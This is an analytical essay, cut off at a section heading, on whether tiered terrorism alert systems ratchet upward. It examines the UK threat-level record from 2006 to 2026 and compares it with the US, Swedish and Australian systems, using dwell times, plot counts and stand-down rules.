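# Lowering alert levels: ratchets, stand-down rules and sunset clauses in tiered threat systems

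## What a tiered alert system is and what it means for one to ratchet

A tiered alert system sorts a danger into a short, ordered set of declared levels and ties protective measures to them. Governments run such systems for terrorism, epidemics and volcanoes, and the AI developer Anthropic uses the same form for its AI Safety Levels, which match safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities could be. These systems are appealing because people who will never see the underlying evidence can learn from a single word roughly how worried to be and which existing plan to use.

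Officials mostly plan for raising alert levels. Fewer systems have written rules for lowering them, and some levels stay high for years. Critics call this a "ratchet", after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. The label is hard to justify, partly because "the level" in many of these systems refers to two separate things.

### The parts of a tiered system

A tiered alert system needs a scale of levels, evidence, someone who uses the evidence to choose a level, and measures that follow from that level. The most mechanical examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, governments tracked one or more data streams, such as case counts, hospital capacity or deaths, and changed the alert level when the numbers reached specified thresholds.

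Terrorism has no equivalent of a daily case count, so terrorism alert systems rely on judgement. The British system is a good example because the UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006) describes it briefly and plainly. Until the summer of 2006, ministers had not published the national threat level or explained to the public how the system worked.

Analysts weigh four main factors. The first is available intelligence, which is usually fragmentary. Specific and reliable warnings are rare, so analysts also consider the general run of terrorist activity, events abroad and previous attacks. The second is capability, which covers the methods attackers could use and the scale of attack they could manage. The third is intentions, which covers their aims and the targets they would consider. The fourth is timescale, a judgement about how close an attack might be. It matters because the alert level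 expresses likelihood in the near term, and some plots take years to mature while others come together quickly. The same four factors appear twenty years later in *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), a page from ProtectUK, the police service that advises businesses on security. Neither document gives a formula for combining the factors or a numerical threshold for lowering the level.

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which the government created in 2003, sets the threat level and informs ministers. In 2006 it covered international terrorism, while the Security Service, MI5, assessed domestic threats. Patel (2019), then home secretary, told Parliament that JTAC decides the level independently of ministers and formally reviews it every six months.

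The names of the scale's five threat levels have not changed since 2006, but the meanings of three have, as the UK Government's *Threat level system updated to include all forms of terrorism* (2019) explains. The right-hand column below gives the response level for each threat level. These pairings are the same in ProtectUK's *Threat Levels* today as they were in 2006.

| Threat level | An attack is... (2006) | An attack is... (since July 2019) | Response level |
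|---|---|---|---|
| Low | unlikely | highly unlikely | Normal |
| Moderate | possible, but not likely | possible, but not likely | Normal |
| Substantial | a strong possibility | likely | Heightened |
| Severe | highly likely | highly likely | Heightened |
| Critical | expected imminently | highly likely in the near future | Exceptional |

The 2019 revision also widened the scale from international terrorism to all terrorism, except Northern Ireland-related terrorism within Northern Ireland, which keeps its own level. "Severe" ratings from before and after the change therefore describe somewhat different things, which matters when graphing the levels over time.

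### Threat level and response level

A threat level is a declared judgement of how likely or serious a danger is, while a response level is the set of protective measures in force. People often confuse the two. In the British system, JTAC sets the threat level, and security practitioners in government and some infrastructure sectors set response levels, taking into account the threat level and the vulnerability of particular places. Threat levels usually cover broad areas of activity, whereas response levels tend to apply to sites, and the same response level can mean different measures at different sites.

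"Normal" means routine security appropriate to the business. "Heightened" means additional measures that an organisation can sustain, and it applies at both the substantial and severe threat levels. "Exceptional" means maximum security against specific threats. A move between substantial and severe, in either direction, therefore need not change any security measures. When JTAC raised the threat level from substantial to severe on 30 April 2026, ProtectUK (2026) advised businesses to review their security plans and consider extra contingencies, but the response level for buildings stayed at "heightened".

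In an older and better-documented case, JTAC lowered the national level from "severe general" to "substantial" in May 2005, under an earlier seven-level scale. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2006), the group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, later found that very little had changed on the ground. The separate threat levels for individual sectors stayed the same, as did the alert states, which determined the security measures. Nobody told the transport industries that the national level had changed, and the Metropolitan Police reported no material effect on its counter-terrorism deployment. The committee questioned the usefulness of a system in which levels could change "with little or no practical effect".

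That complaint is fair, but the committee did not dwell on what follows from it. If lowering the threat level removes no protection, it has little effect on safety and also saves nobody any money or trouble. Anyone who claims an alert system is stuck has to specify whether the threat level or the protective measures are stuck, because the threat level can come down while every barrier and bag search stays in place.

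### Why counting rises and falls shows almost nothing

The idea of a ratchet in political economy owes much to Robert Higgs, whose 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* explained the growth of American government in the twentieth century through crisis, ideology and the constraints on government. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a symposium that is still developing the framework. Government has no fixed maximum size. Each crisis can leave it a little larger than it would otherwise have been, and these increases accumulate.

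A threat scale has a top rung, so nothing can pile up. Number the British levels from 1 to 5, and over any period let $U$ be the total number of rungs climbed and $D$ the total number descended. Then

$$U - D = L_{\text{end}} - L_{\text{start}}$$

and the right-hand side can never be more than 4. Over twenty years of frequent changes the climbs and the descents must come out nearly equal. This is pure arithmetic, and it holds for a perfectly calibrated system and for a hopelessly sticky one alike. An official who points out that the level has come down as often as it has gone up has therefore said almost nothing.

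Counting announcements instead of the number of levels moved can be misleading. If officials raise the alert two levels at a time in a scare and then bring it back down one level at a time, they will announce twice as many reductions as increases, and the system will look biased towards lowering.

Two alert systems can rise and fall equally often but spend very different amounts of time at the high level. If each has ten rises and ten falls in ten years, a system that stays high for a week each time spends about 2% of the decade there, while one that stays high for eleven months each time spends about 92%.

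An alert system ratchets when its levels or measures tend to go up more readily than they come down, beyond what the danger itself explains. They can still come down. Four signs can suggest a ratchet, though none is conclusive on its own.

### Four signs of a ratchet

Long dwell times at high levels are the most obvious sign of a ratchet. Dwell time is how long a system stays at one level before it changes, and the useful comparison is between spells at high levels and spells at low ones. A level is more likely to stick one or two rungs below the top, where the measures are burdensome but bearable, than at the top itself. ProtectUK's guidance to businesses describes critical, the top level, as unlikely to last long because it puts such a strain on the agencies and potentially on industry. That strain alone will bring the level down. "Heightened" measures are sustainable by definition, so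 people can forget to stop them.

Another sign of a ratchet is a floor that never drops. The floor is the lowest level a system uses in practice, which may be well above the lowest on its scale. In 2005, JTAC lowered the level to "substantial", which by definition required a group with both the capability and a current intent to attack, but it stated in the same report that no such group existed at the time. The Intelligence and Security Committee remarked that the new level was perhaps still higher than the definitions warranted, and explained that analysts had considered the overall pattern of worrying activity serious enough to keep it high. The floor in this case seems to have been based more on unease than on the written definition. The definitions themselves can also create a floor. Since 2019, "low" has required an attack to be "highly unlikely" rather than just "unlikely", so a system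 could now stay above "low" even if nobody were reluctant to lower the level.

A ratchet also applies different standards of evidence, so that thin evidence is enough to raise the level but only strong evidence is enough to lower it. British ministers worried early on about levels rising on thin evidence. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee Inquiry* (2003), which followed the Bali bombings of October 2002, they wrote that they wanted to prevent "any general upward drift" in threat levels. They saw pressure to raise levels even without reliable specific intelligence, on the basis that nothing could be ruled out, and feared that this drift would devalue the whole system. This is good evidence that insiders recognised the hazard, but not that the drift took place.

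The run-up to May 2005 fits the pattern only in part, because JTAC had raised the level in November 2003 on credible intelligence of a plot, not on thin evidence. The police broke up that plot, and other plots kept the level high through 2004. By November 2004 JTAC had no intelligence of a current credible plot, but it kept the level high because some people under investigation were "likely" to be planning something. It did so again in February 2005 for much the same reason, and lowered the level only after investigators had followed up their leads and discounted them. The evidence for keeping the level high was therefore weaker than the evidence for raising it. Six weeks after JTAC lowered the level, suicide bombers attacked London's transport network. The attack makes the earlier caution hard to dismiss, though the committee judged the decision to lower the level not unreasonable on what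 JTAC knew at the time.

The last sign, a temporary measure becoming permanent, appears on the response ladder. According to an article on the history site Bunk, a US Senate committee in the 1970s found 470 provisions in the federal code that gave the president extraordinary powers in an emergency. Four obsolete proclamations of emergency were still in effect. A measure can stay in force after the reason for it has passed, without anyone justifying it again, even while the published threat level rises and falls freely.

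### A ratchet or a danger that has stayed high

All four signs can appear in a system that isn't ratcheting. If the danger has been high for fifteen years, a well-run system will show long dwell times and a high floor, and its "temporary" measures will still be in place because people still need them.

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, raised this kind of objection to a related theory, that each national emergency leaves the executive with more power than it had before. They argued that its proponents had supplied no mechanism that would let powers rise but stop them from falling. They also thought that long-term changes in technology and population explained the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies did. Both points apply to alert levels. Anyone who alleges a ratchet needs to explain what keeps the level up and show that a lasting change in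 the danger does not explain it just as well.

In Britain, the innocent explanation has real support. When JTAC lowered the level in November 2019, Counter Terrorism Policing's *Terrorism threat level lowered to Substantial* reported around 800 live investigations and 24 plots thwarted since March 2017. The UK Government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) attributed the latest rise only in part to a stabbing in north London, and said the threat had been growing for some time. In October 2026 the head of MI5 again spoke of an increased threat, driven in significant part by extreme right-wing terrorism, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. These statements are evidence, but they come from the police, the government and MI5, which are all involved in the alert system. The number of investigations also depends on how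 many investigators there are.

A cleaner test is to find two moments when the danger was about the same and see whether the alert level was the same. If the level was higher the second time only because there had been a scare in between, the system has ratcheted. The British system passed this test at least once. JTAC raised the level after two attacks in the autumn of 2021 and returned it to its earlier level the following February. The Home Office's *Security Update* (2022) records that JTAC judged the threat to be consistent with what it had been before the attacks. One case does not show that the system never ratchets, but it does rule out the strict claim that levels never return to where they started.

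### Terms for coming down

Some asymmetry is deliberate. Hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for raising and lowering a level, stops small fluctuations from flipping the level back and forth. In the model of New York City in *Social distancing and mask-wearing could avoid recurrent stay-at-home restrictions*, restrictions return when new COVID-19 hospitalisations exceed 2 per 100,000 residents a day and relax only once the rate has dropped to 0.8. At a rate of 1.5, restrictions might or might not be in force, depending on which threshold the rate last crossed. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* gives the general form, in which measures begin when estimated daily cases per 100,000 people exceed $B_{\text{on}}$, last for at least $L$ days, and end only when cases fall below $B_{\text{off}}$, where $B_{\text{off}} < B_{\text{on}}$.

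From outside, this can look just like a ratchet, and it would fail the test above. But somebody chose the gap in advance and can justify its width, so only stickiness beyond that gap needs explaining.

A stand-down criterion is a condition, written in advance, that permits or requires officials to lower a level. The 0.8 in the New York model is an example. *De-escalation strategies for non-pharmaceutical interventions following infectious disease outbreaks* reviewed the literature on easing COVID-19 measures and found mostly criteria such as the ability to monitor cases and their contacts, the ability to treat all patients within normal hospital capacity, and an acceptable number of cases. Whether a criterion permits or requires a lower level matters because officials who are only permitted to lower it can keep choosing not to.

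A quiet period is a set time without signs of danger that must pass before a level comes down. The model's minimum of $L$ days, by contrast, runs from the day the measures begin, whatever happens in the meantime.

A sunset clause ends a measure on a stated date unless someone acts to renew it. Under a stand-down criterion or a quiet period, the measure stays until there is some evidence that the danger has receded. Under a sunset clause, the measure ends without such evidence, and anyone who wants it to continue has to make the case.

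## Checking whether a level is stuck: the UK terrorism threat level, 2006 to 2026

The British threat level is good to practise on because the government has published every change since 1 August 2006, and there have been few enough to check by hand. The table lists the changes in the national level, which covered only international terrorism before July 2019.

| Date | New level | Days until next change | What had just happened |
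|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2006 | Severe (first published level) | 9 | |
| 10 August 2006 | Critical | 3 | Discovery of a plot against transatlantic aircraft |
| 13 August 2006 | Severe | 321 | |
| 30 June 2007 | Critical | 4 | Glasgow Airport attack |
| 4 July 2007 | Severe | 747 | |
| 20 July 2009 | Substantial | 186 | |
| 22 January 2010 | Severe | 535 | |
| 11 July 2011 | Substantial | 1,145 | |
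| 29 August 2014 | Severe | 998 | |
| 23 May 2017 | Critical | 4 | Manchester Arena bombing |
| 27 May 2017 | Severe | 111 | |
| 15 September 2017 | Critical | 2 | Parsons Green bombing |
| 17 September 2017 | Severe | 778 | |
| 4 November 2019 | Substantial | 365 | |
| 3 November 2020 | Severe | 93 | Attack in Vienna |
| 4 February 2021 | Substantial | 284 | |
| 15 November 2021 | Severe | 86 | Liverpool Women's Hospital bombing |
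| 9 February 2022 | Substantial | 1,541 | |
| 30 April 2026 | Severe | 219 so far | Golders Green stabbing |

The security minister gave the level as severe in his foreword to the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026), published on 14 October. The latest dated confirmation is a blog post of 18 November by Uniyal (2026), *U.S. Embassies Issue Europe-Wide Terror Alert Ahead of Christmas*, which quotes a report that the level was severe. The counts here are based on the assumption that it stayed there until 5 December 2026. If JTAC had lowered it on 19 November, the share of time at severe or above would drop by only 0.2 percentage points.

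### Adding up the days

The totals below add up the third column and count the day of each change as the first day at the new level. The level was severe or critical for 3,910 of the 7,431 days from 1 August 2006 to 5 December 2026 (52.6%) and substantial for the other 3,521 (47.4%). It was never moderate or low. It was critical for only 13 days, in four episodes of two to four days each.

JTAC raised the level nine times and lowered it nine times, always by one step. The counts had to be equal because the level was severe at the start and is severe now.

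Every critical episode began and ended at severe, so it makes sense to count severe and critical together as one high spell. The high spells lasted 1,084, 535, 1,893, 93 and 86 days, and the current one has reached 219. The spells at substantial lasted 186, 1,145, 365, 284 and 1,541 days. The completed high spells averaged 738 days, only slightly longer than the 704-day average at substantial. The medians are further apart, at 535 and 365 days, but with five completed spells of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

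The first high spell lasted longer than 1,084 days, because it began before the government started publishing threat levels. If JTAC raised the level straight after the London bombings of July 2005, the spell was about 390 days longer. That would raise the average for high spells to 816 days, which still isn't far from 704.

The level was severe or critical on 72.5% of days up to 4 November 2019 and on 15.4% of days since then, even counting the current spell. By October 2019 it had been at severe or above for more than five years without a break, which was good reason to suspect a ratchet. But the next two rises each ended in about three months.

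I picked that dividing line after looking at the data, which makes the contrast look sharper than it should.

Dividing the record at 1 August 2016 instead gives 63.6% before and 42.0% after. The rewording of "substantial" in July 2019 may also have made it easier to lower the threat level that far.

The current spell is already more than twice as long as either of the previous two, but still far shorter than the three that began before 2019.

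### A floor that has never moved

The UK terrorism threat level has not spent a single day at moderate in twenty years, which looks like a strong sign of a ratchet. The reason isn't that British officials refuse to use the lower half of the scale, because they have used it for another threat. From September 2010 MI5 published a separate level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Great Britain, which it had just raised from moderate to substantial, according to the government notice *Increased risk of Irish-related terrorism*. MI5 lowered that level to moderate in October 2012, raised it in May 2016 and lowered it again in March 2018. It was moderate for 1,804 of the 3,224 days it existed as a published level, or 56%.

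That level stood at moderate when it was merged into the new national level in July 2019. The new level also covered right-wing and left-wing terrorism. According to Professional Security, the official reason was that right-wing terrorist activity had increased and the public should be properly informed about the threats it faced.

A merged level is harder to bring down. The chance of an attack of any kind is at least as great as the chance of an attack of one particular kind. If the kinds are independent and kind $i$ has probability $p_i$ over some period, the chance of at least one attack is

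$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If three kinds of terrorism each have a 30% chance of producing an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 66%. Each would be "possible, but not likely" on its own scale, but together they would be "likely". The merger therefore made moderate harder to reach, and it also hid from the public the one British level that had reached it. It did not create the British floor, since the international level had never gone below substantial either.

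The definitions of the threat levels contain no numbers, so estimating how rare attacks must be for "moderate" to be right requires some assumptions. *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), the Home Office's announcement of the latest rise, defines "severe" as meaning that an attack is highly likely in the next six months. Suppose that "likely" means more than 50%, that "highly likely" means more than 80%, and that attacks arrive at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of at least one attack in six months is then $1 - e^{-\lambda/2}$. On these assumptions, moderate means fewer than about 1.4 attacks a year, which keeps the chance below 50%, and severe means more than about 3.2, which puts it above 80%.

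Britain had three terrorist attacks between July 2021 and mid-November 2022, according to *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, from the think tank RUSI. That is about 2.25 a year, which falls within substantial, the level in force for most of that time, so the floor is defensible for those sixteen months. But three attacks are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.6 a year (a 95% interval). That range covers moderate, substantial and severe, so nobody can tell from attacks alone whether JTAC set the threat one level too high.

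### Northern Ireland's eleven years at severe

The level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Northern Ireland is the best candidate for a stuck level in the British record. It was severe when MI5 first published it on 24 September 2010, and it stayed severe for 4,197 days, or eleven and a half years. According to the notices collected with MI5's *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced* (2024), MI5 lowered the level to substantial on 22 March 2022, raised it to severe on 28 March 2023, a few weeks after gunmen shot the detective John Caldwell, and lowered it to substantial again on 6 March 2024. It was still substantial in June 2026, according to an archived copy of the government page *Terrorism and national emergencies*.

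Announcing the first reduction, the Northern Ireland secretary credited the police and MI5 with "hard won gains over the past decade". Those gains may have reduced the danger slowly, so that it fell from severe to substantial only in 2022 and MI5 lowered the level on time. But the danger may also have fallen to substantial years earlier, and MI5 waited to lower the level. The notices contain no figures that would show which happened.

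After 2022, the level moved easily. The spell at substantial lasted 371 days and the second spell at severe lasted 344. As with the national level after 2019, shorter spells followed a very long one. The level returned to substantial within a year of going up, which a strict ratchet would have prevented.

### Did the danger itself stay high?

MI5 and the police regularly announce how many plots they have disrupted. The periods they use overlap, but the rates can still be compared with the threat level. The first row below uses the police figure of 24 plots since March 2017. The others come from Reuters' *UK has foiled 31 terror plots in the last four years* (2021), RUSI and Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update*.

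| Period | Disrupted plots | Plots per year | Share of days at severe or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to November 2019 | 24 | 9.0 | 100% |
| September 2017 to September 2021 | 31 | 7.8 | 60% |
| July 2021 to November 2022 | 8 | 6.0 | about 18% |
| January 2020 to October 2025 | 19 | 3.3 | 8% |

The more plots there were, the more time the level spent at severe. This is the best evidence in the public record that the long spell from 2014 to 2019 reflected a real danger, at least in its last two and a half years, and that the level came down because the danger fell. It provides no evidence about 2014 to 2016 or the long spell that ended in 2009.

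Disrupted plots are an imperfect check on the threat level. JTAC sees the same intelligence that MI5 uses to find plots, so the two series aren't independent. The number of disrupted plots also depends on the skill of investigators, not just the ambition of terrorists. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that his teams now mostly investigate individuals and small groups instead of larger networks. A lone attacker with a knife may never produce anything that MI5 would count as a late-stage plot.

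The 24 plots up to November 2019 and the 19 from January 2020 to October 2025 add up to 43. But in October 2024, a year earlier, McCallum had already given a total of 43 late-stage plots since 2017, as ABC News' *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise* reported. If everyone counted in the same way, MI5 and the police disrupted hardly any late-stage plots in the year to October 2025. Yet in autumn 2025 McCallum described the volume of terrorism investigations as near a record, which would have suggested that the danger was rising while the plot count suggested it was falling.

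Arrests are a worse guide. Police made 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in 2025, against 250 in 2024, but the Home Office attributes 2,779 of them to support for Palestine Action, which the government banned in July 2025. The other 255 are 2% more than the 2024 total. *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (Home Office, 2026) gives a ten-year median of 238 arrests a year, and 234 arrests for the year to June 2025. Without the Palestine Action arrests, recent totals are close to the median for a decade in which the level spent years at severe and years at substantial, so an analyst who set the level by arrests would have had little reason to change it.

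The same statistics show 275 people in custody for terrorism and terrorism-connected offences, the most since comparable records began. That number depends on sentences and on arrests made years ago, so it can keep rising after the danger has peaked.

### Quick to rise, but not after every attack

Seven of the nine rises came within days of an attack or the discovery of a plot. The level also came down from critical within days. In May 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, said the level was raised because a wider group might be behind the Manchester bombing. Four days later, with 11 suspects in custody, she announced the reduction. Reductions from severe to substantial have taken from 86 days to more than five years.

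To some extent, raising the level probably requires a lower standard of evidence than lowering it. In November 2020, an attack in another country was enough to prompt a rise. But attacks do not raise the level automatically. The three attacks of 2021 and 2022 led to only one rise, and the level stayed at substantial after the Manchester attack that McCallum mentioned in his October 2025 speech.

The rise of April 2026 fits poorly with the view that the system is biased towards higher levels. Jarvis (2026), in *UK National Threat Level*, a letter to the chair of the Home Affairs Committee, wrote that JTAC had completed a review on 30 April, the day after the stabbing in Golders Green. He attributed the increased threat to individuals and small groups in Britain with Islamist or extreme right-wing aims. The Home Office's announcement also mentioned, as background, state-linked threats that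 were encouraging violence, including against Jewish people.

If the threat had been rising for some time, as the government said, JTAC kept the level at substantial for part of that time. The threat may have been approaching the threshold for a higher level until the stabbing pushed it over, or it may have crossed the threshold earlier and JTAC was slow to react. In the second case, the level was slow to rise, which is the reverse of a ratchet. McCallum's remark about near-record investigations, made six months before the level was raised, gives this explanation some support. In his October 2026 speech, covered by Anadolu Agency, he said the most marked trend of the past year was a growing number of right-wing cases in which anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances tipped into terrorist intent.

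### Twenty years of heightened security

Substantial and severe both correspond to a "heightened" response. The national threat level has not been below substantial since publication began, so the corresponding response has been heightened for 7,418 days, exceptional for 13, and never normal, the level that calls for routine security. Individual sites can depart from this national pairing. The moves between severe and substantial, which make up most of the table, did not change the response level.

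Some emergency measures do end on time. When JTAC lowered the level from critical in September 2017, the home secretary said that the soldiers who had taken over guard duties would return to their original positions within days. In April 2026, the government added £25 million to protect Jewish communities, bringing the year's total to £58 million, and promised fast-tracked legislation with new powers to ban the activities of state-backed organisations. The money was for that year, but the announcement gave no end date for the powers and did not tie them to the threat level, so a return to substantial would not by itself remove them.

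### What nobody outside can check

*Terrorism and national emergencies* states that threat levels have no expiry date, and the six-month horizon doesn't set one. The level was still severe in November 2026, although six months from 30 April had ended on 30 October. The six months presumably restart every day, so the forecast never runs out and there is no date on which it has clearly failed.

Six months without an attack would not prove the forecast wrong. Police may have stopped the attack that JTAC expected, and the level itself may have helped by putting more officers on the streets. With many spells at each level, one could compare how often attacks followed, but there have been only six at severe and five at substantial.

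The record does not include decisions to leave the level unchanged. If the six-monthly reviews that Patel described in 2019 were already running in 2014, JTAC held about ten of them during the long spell that ended in November 2019. At each review, analysts must have decided against lowering the level to substantial. They may have had fresh evidence every time, set a deliberately cautious threshold for lowering, or been reluctant to be the ones who lowered it. Without published criteria, the table cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce the same entries.

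## Comparing other countries' long-running alerts with those that came down

For twenty years, Britain's threat level has stayed in the top three of five tiers. Several other countries have used similar scales over the same period, and their records help show how much of this pattern is specific to Britain.

### The American colour codes, 2002 to 2011

The United States has abandoned its colour-coded scale, so its record is complete. President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System on 12 March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its five colours were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). They reflected both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, according to *Homeland Security Advisory System*, a guide for city residents from the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security. The system started at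 yellow, and the table lists every rise after that.

| Raised | Scope | New colour | Days until lowered | What officials cited when lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Whole country | Orange | 14 | The September 11 anniversary had passed; disrupted plots |
| 7 February 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 20 | The Hajj had ended; new protective steps |
| 17 March 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 30 | A review of intelligence |
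| 20 May 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 10 | Fewer warnings; Memorial Day had passed |
| 21 December 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 19 | The holidays had passed |
| 1 August 2004 | Financial firms in three areas | Orange | 101 | Permanent protective measures |
| 7 July 2005 | Mass transit | Orange | 36 | Long-term protective measures |
| 10 August 2006 | Flights from Britain | Red | 3 | Britain lowered its own level the same day |
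| 10 August 2006 | All other commercial flights | Orange | Never lowered | |

The whole country was at orange for 93 days in total, or about 3% of the system's life, and never for more than 30 days at a time, whereas Britain had long spells at severe. After 9 January 2004 the nationwide colour stayed at yellow for more than seven years, and officials raised the alert only for particular industries. They used red once, for flights from Britain, after the discovery of the transatlantic aircraft plot, which also led Britain to raise its own level to critical.

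Officials lowered the alert level from orange quickly in 2002 and 2003, largely because they had been worried about particular occasions. In four of the five nationwide reductions, they mentioned that a date had passed. Once a period such as the holidays is over, officials can lower the level without having to prove that terrorists have given up.

The alerts for banks and public transport, by contrast, were lowered because some of the extra security had become permanent. When the Department of Homeland Security lowered the alert for financial firms in November 2004, it cited permanent protective measures that had not existed before August. It gave much the same reason for public transport the following year. This is defensible, since better protection can reduce the risk of a successful attack, but it means the threat level fell while the response ratcheted up. When the alert fell from red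 to orange in August 2006, the new ban on liquids in hand luggage also stayed fully in force.

The orange alert for commercial flights stayed in place for more than four and a half years, until the scale itself ended. Officials had announced as many reductions as rises, eight of each, but the last rise moved flights from Britain up two colours and the last reduction brought them down only one.

The level never went below yellow, according to a timeline by KVIA, a Texas television station, so blue and green went unused. Part of the explanation may be that the colours had little effect on federal agencies. In a 2004 General Accounting Office survey, described by the Transparency Policy Project, agencies reported that moving between yellow and orange had minimal impact because they kept security high all the time. Agencies that barely reacted to orange would probably not have relaxed at blue.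 Sixteen of the 24 agencies had heard about a higher level from the media before officials told them. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* also listed vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures among the system's problems.

In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with alerts that carry end dates, according to City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*. The redesign ended both the permanent yellow and the permanent orange for flights without officials having to declare that the danger had fallen, so it should not be counted as a reduction.

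### Four countries and the same wave of terrorism

Britain, Australia, Spain and Sweden all raised their alert levels within a span of about fifteen months in 2014 and 2015, when Islamic State was near the height of its power. This makes it possible to compare how long each country took to lower its level again.

| Country | Raised | Lowered | Time at the higher level | Latest dated confirmation |
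|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | November 2015 (3 to 4) | March 2016 | Under 4 months | 3 of 5, January 2026 |
| Britain | 29 August 2014 (substantial to severe) | 4 November 2019 | 5 years 2 months, including two short spells at critical | Severe, November 2026 |
| Australia | September 2014 (to "probable") | 28 November 2022 | 8 years 2 months | Probable, June 2026 |
| Spain | 26 June 2015 (3 to 4) | Not lowered | 11 years so far | 4 of 5, June 2026 |

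The raised alerts lasted from a few months to more than a decade. Some of that variation must come from differences in the number of extremists in each country and the attacks it suffered. But Sweden, Britain and Spain all went from the third level to the fourth, so the starting level doesn't explain it.

### Sweden waited for a lasting fall

The head of the Swedish Security Service sets the country's terrorist threat level, relying largely on assessments by the National Centre for Terrorist Threat Assessment, a working group of analysts from three agencies. When the service lowered the level in 2016, the home affairs minister backed the decision and said the service had made it independently, according to The Local's *Sweden no longer on high terror threat alert* (2016). The lower level lasted almost seven and a half years.

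The service raised the level again on 17 August 2023. The Swedish Ministry of Justice's *Swedish Security Service raises terror threat level* (2023) attributed the decision to a worsening security situation in which Sweden had gone from a "legitimate" target for extremists to a "prioritised" one. Qur'an burnings in Sweden had made the country prominent in Islamist propaganda. This reason was specific enough that people could tell when it no longer applied.

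Sweden's original reason for being at level 4 had gone at least four months before the level came down. According to the National Centre for Terrorist Threat Assessment's *Annual Assessment 2026* (2026), propagandists turned their attention from Sweden to the Middle East after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and the threat to Sweden gradually decreased during 2024. In January 2025 the head of the Swedish Security Service nevertheless kept the level at 4. The service's *Assessment of the terrorist threat 2025* (2025), published the next month, reported that extremists had gone back to seeing Sweden as a legitimate target and part of the West. Sweden lowered the level on 23 May 2025, after 645 days.

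The centre says the level came down partly because analysts judged the decrease to be "relatively permanent". Waiting for that is sensible, and it works like a quiet period, except that nobody published its length in advance. An outsider in January 2025 therefore could not have told whether the service was waiting for more evidence or was reluctant to lower the level.

The Swedish Security Service's *Decrease in the terrorist threat level from high to elevated* (2025) gave unusually full reasons for the reduction: weaker propaganda, weaker reactions to it, less intelligence about possible attacks, and the effect of Swedish counter-terrorism work. It did not announce the end of any protective measure. *Lowering of terror threat level*, on the Swedish authorities' emergency information site Krisinformation.se, passed on the service's advice that authorities keep taking appropriate security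 measures.

In January 2026 the head of the Swedish Security Service renewed the decision to stay at level 3, according to the service's *The elevated terrorist threat level remains due to the serious security situation* (2026). Sweden therefore moves between 3 and 4 without much trouble. But it was at level 2 until late 2010 and has not returned, according to the Government of Sweden's *Swedish Security Service lowers terrorist threat level* (2025). For fifteen years its lowest level has been 3, the middle of the scale, as yellow was in America and substantial has been in Britain.

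### Australia went below the middle

Australia is the exception. It spent 616 days between November 2022 and August 2024 at "possible", which is below "probable", the middle level of its scale.

The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) decided to lower the level after finding that the factors behind the 2014 rise had disappeared or weakened. In particular, fewer extremists intended to attack in Australia, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' press release *National terrorism threat level* (2022). In a press conference that the department transcribed, ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, also mentioned a smaller caseload. At the same press conference, the home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, said the government would always accept such advice from its agencies and promised that terrorism would get no less attention. The financial-crime regulator, AUSTRAC, cautioned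 businesses in *Australia's national terrorism threat level downgraded* that a lower threat of attack did not mean a lower risk of terrorism financing.

Burgess also predicted that the level would have to go up again, which people lowering a level rarely do. VOA reported him as saying that he could almost guarantee it, and that this was "no reason to refrain from lowering it". When he raised the level on 5 August 2024, he repeated the prediction and stood by the earlier reduction. *National Terrorism Threat Level* (Burgess, 2024) defined "probable" as a greater than 50% chance of an attack or attack planning in Australia within twelve months.

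This number can be roughly compared with the record. When officials lowered the level, they had counted 21 major disruptions of attack plans since 2014. The count was 24 disrupted attacks when they raised it and 31 foiled plots by June 2026. That works out at about 2.6 a year during the long period at probable, 1.8 at possible and 3.7 since the level was raised. As in Britain, the level was lower when there were fewer plots.

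Taken literally, though, 1.8 plots a year is too many for "possible". By the calculation used for Britain, the chance of at least one in twelve months would be about 83%, well above 50% even without counting the attacks that nobody stopped. Three plots are too few to be sure, since the underlying rate could have been as low as about 0.4 a year, and officials may not have counted the same way each time. Still, nothing here suggests that ASIO kept the level too high. If anything, it may have been slow to raise the level, because Burgess said there had been eight attacks or disruptions with a possible terrorist link in the four months before he did so.

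In December 2025 attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Australia's threat level was still "probable" in June 2026. Xinhua's *Australia facing unprecedented number of terror threats* (2026) quotes Burgess explaining that the next level, "expected", applies only when ASIO has intelligence about a specific attack, which it did not. He added that politically motivated violence was becoming more likely than "probable" suggests. Jose's *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns* (2026) reports him saying that the designation did not accurately capture the threats Australia faced.

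### Spain changes the measures and keeps the level

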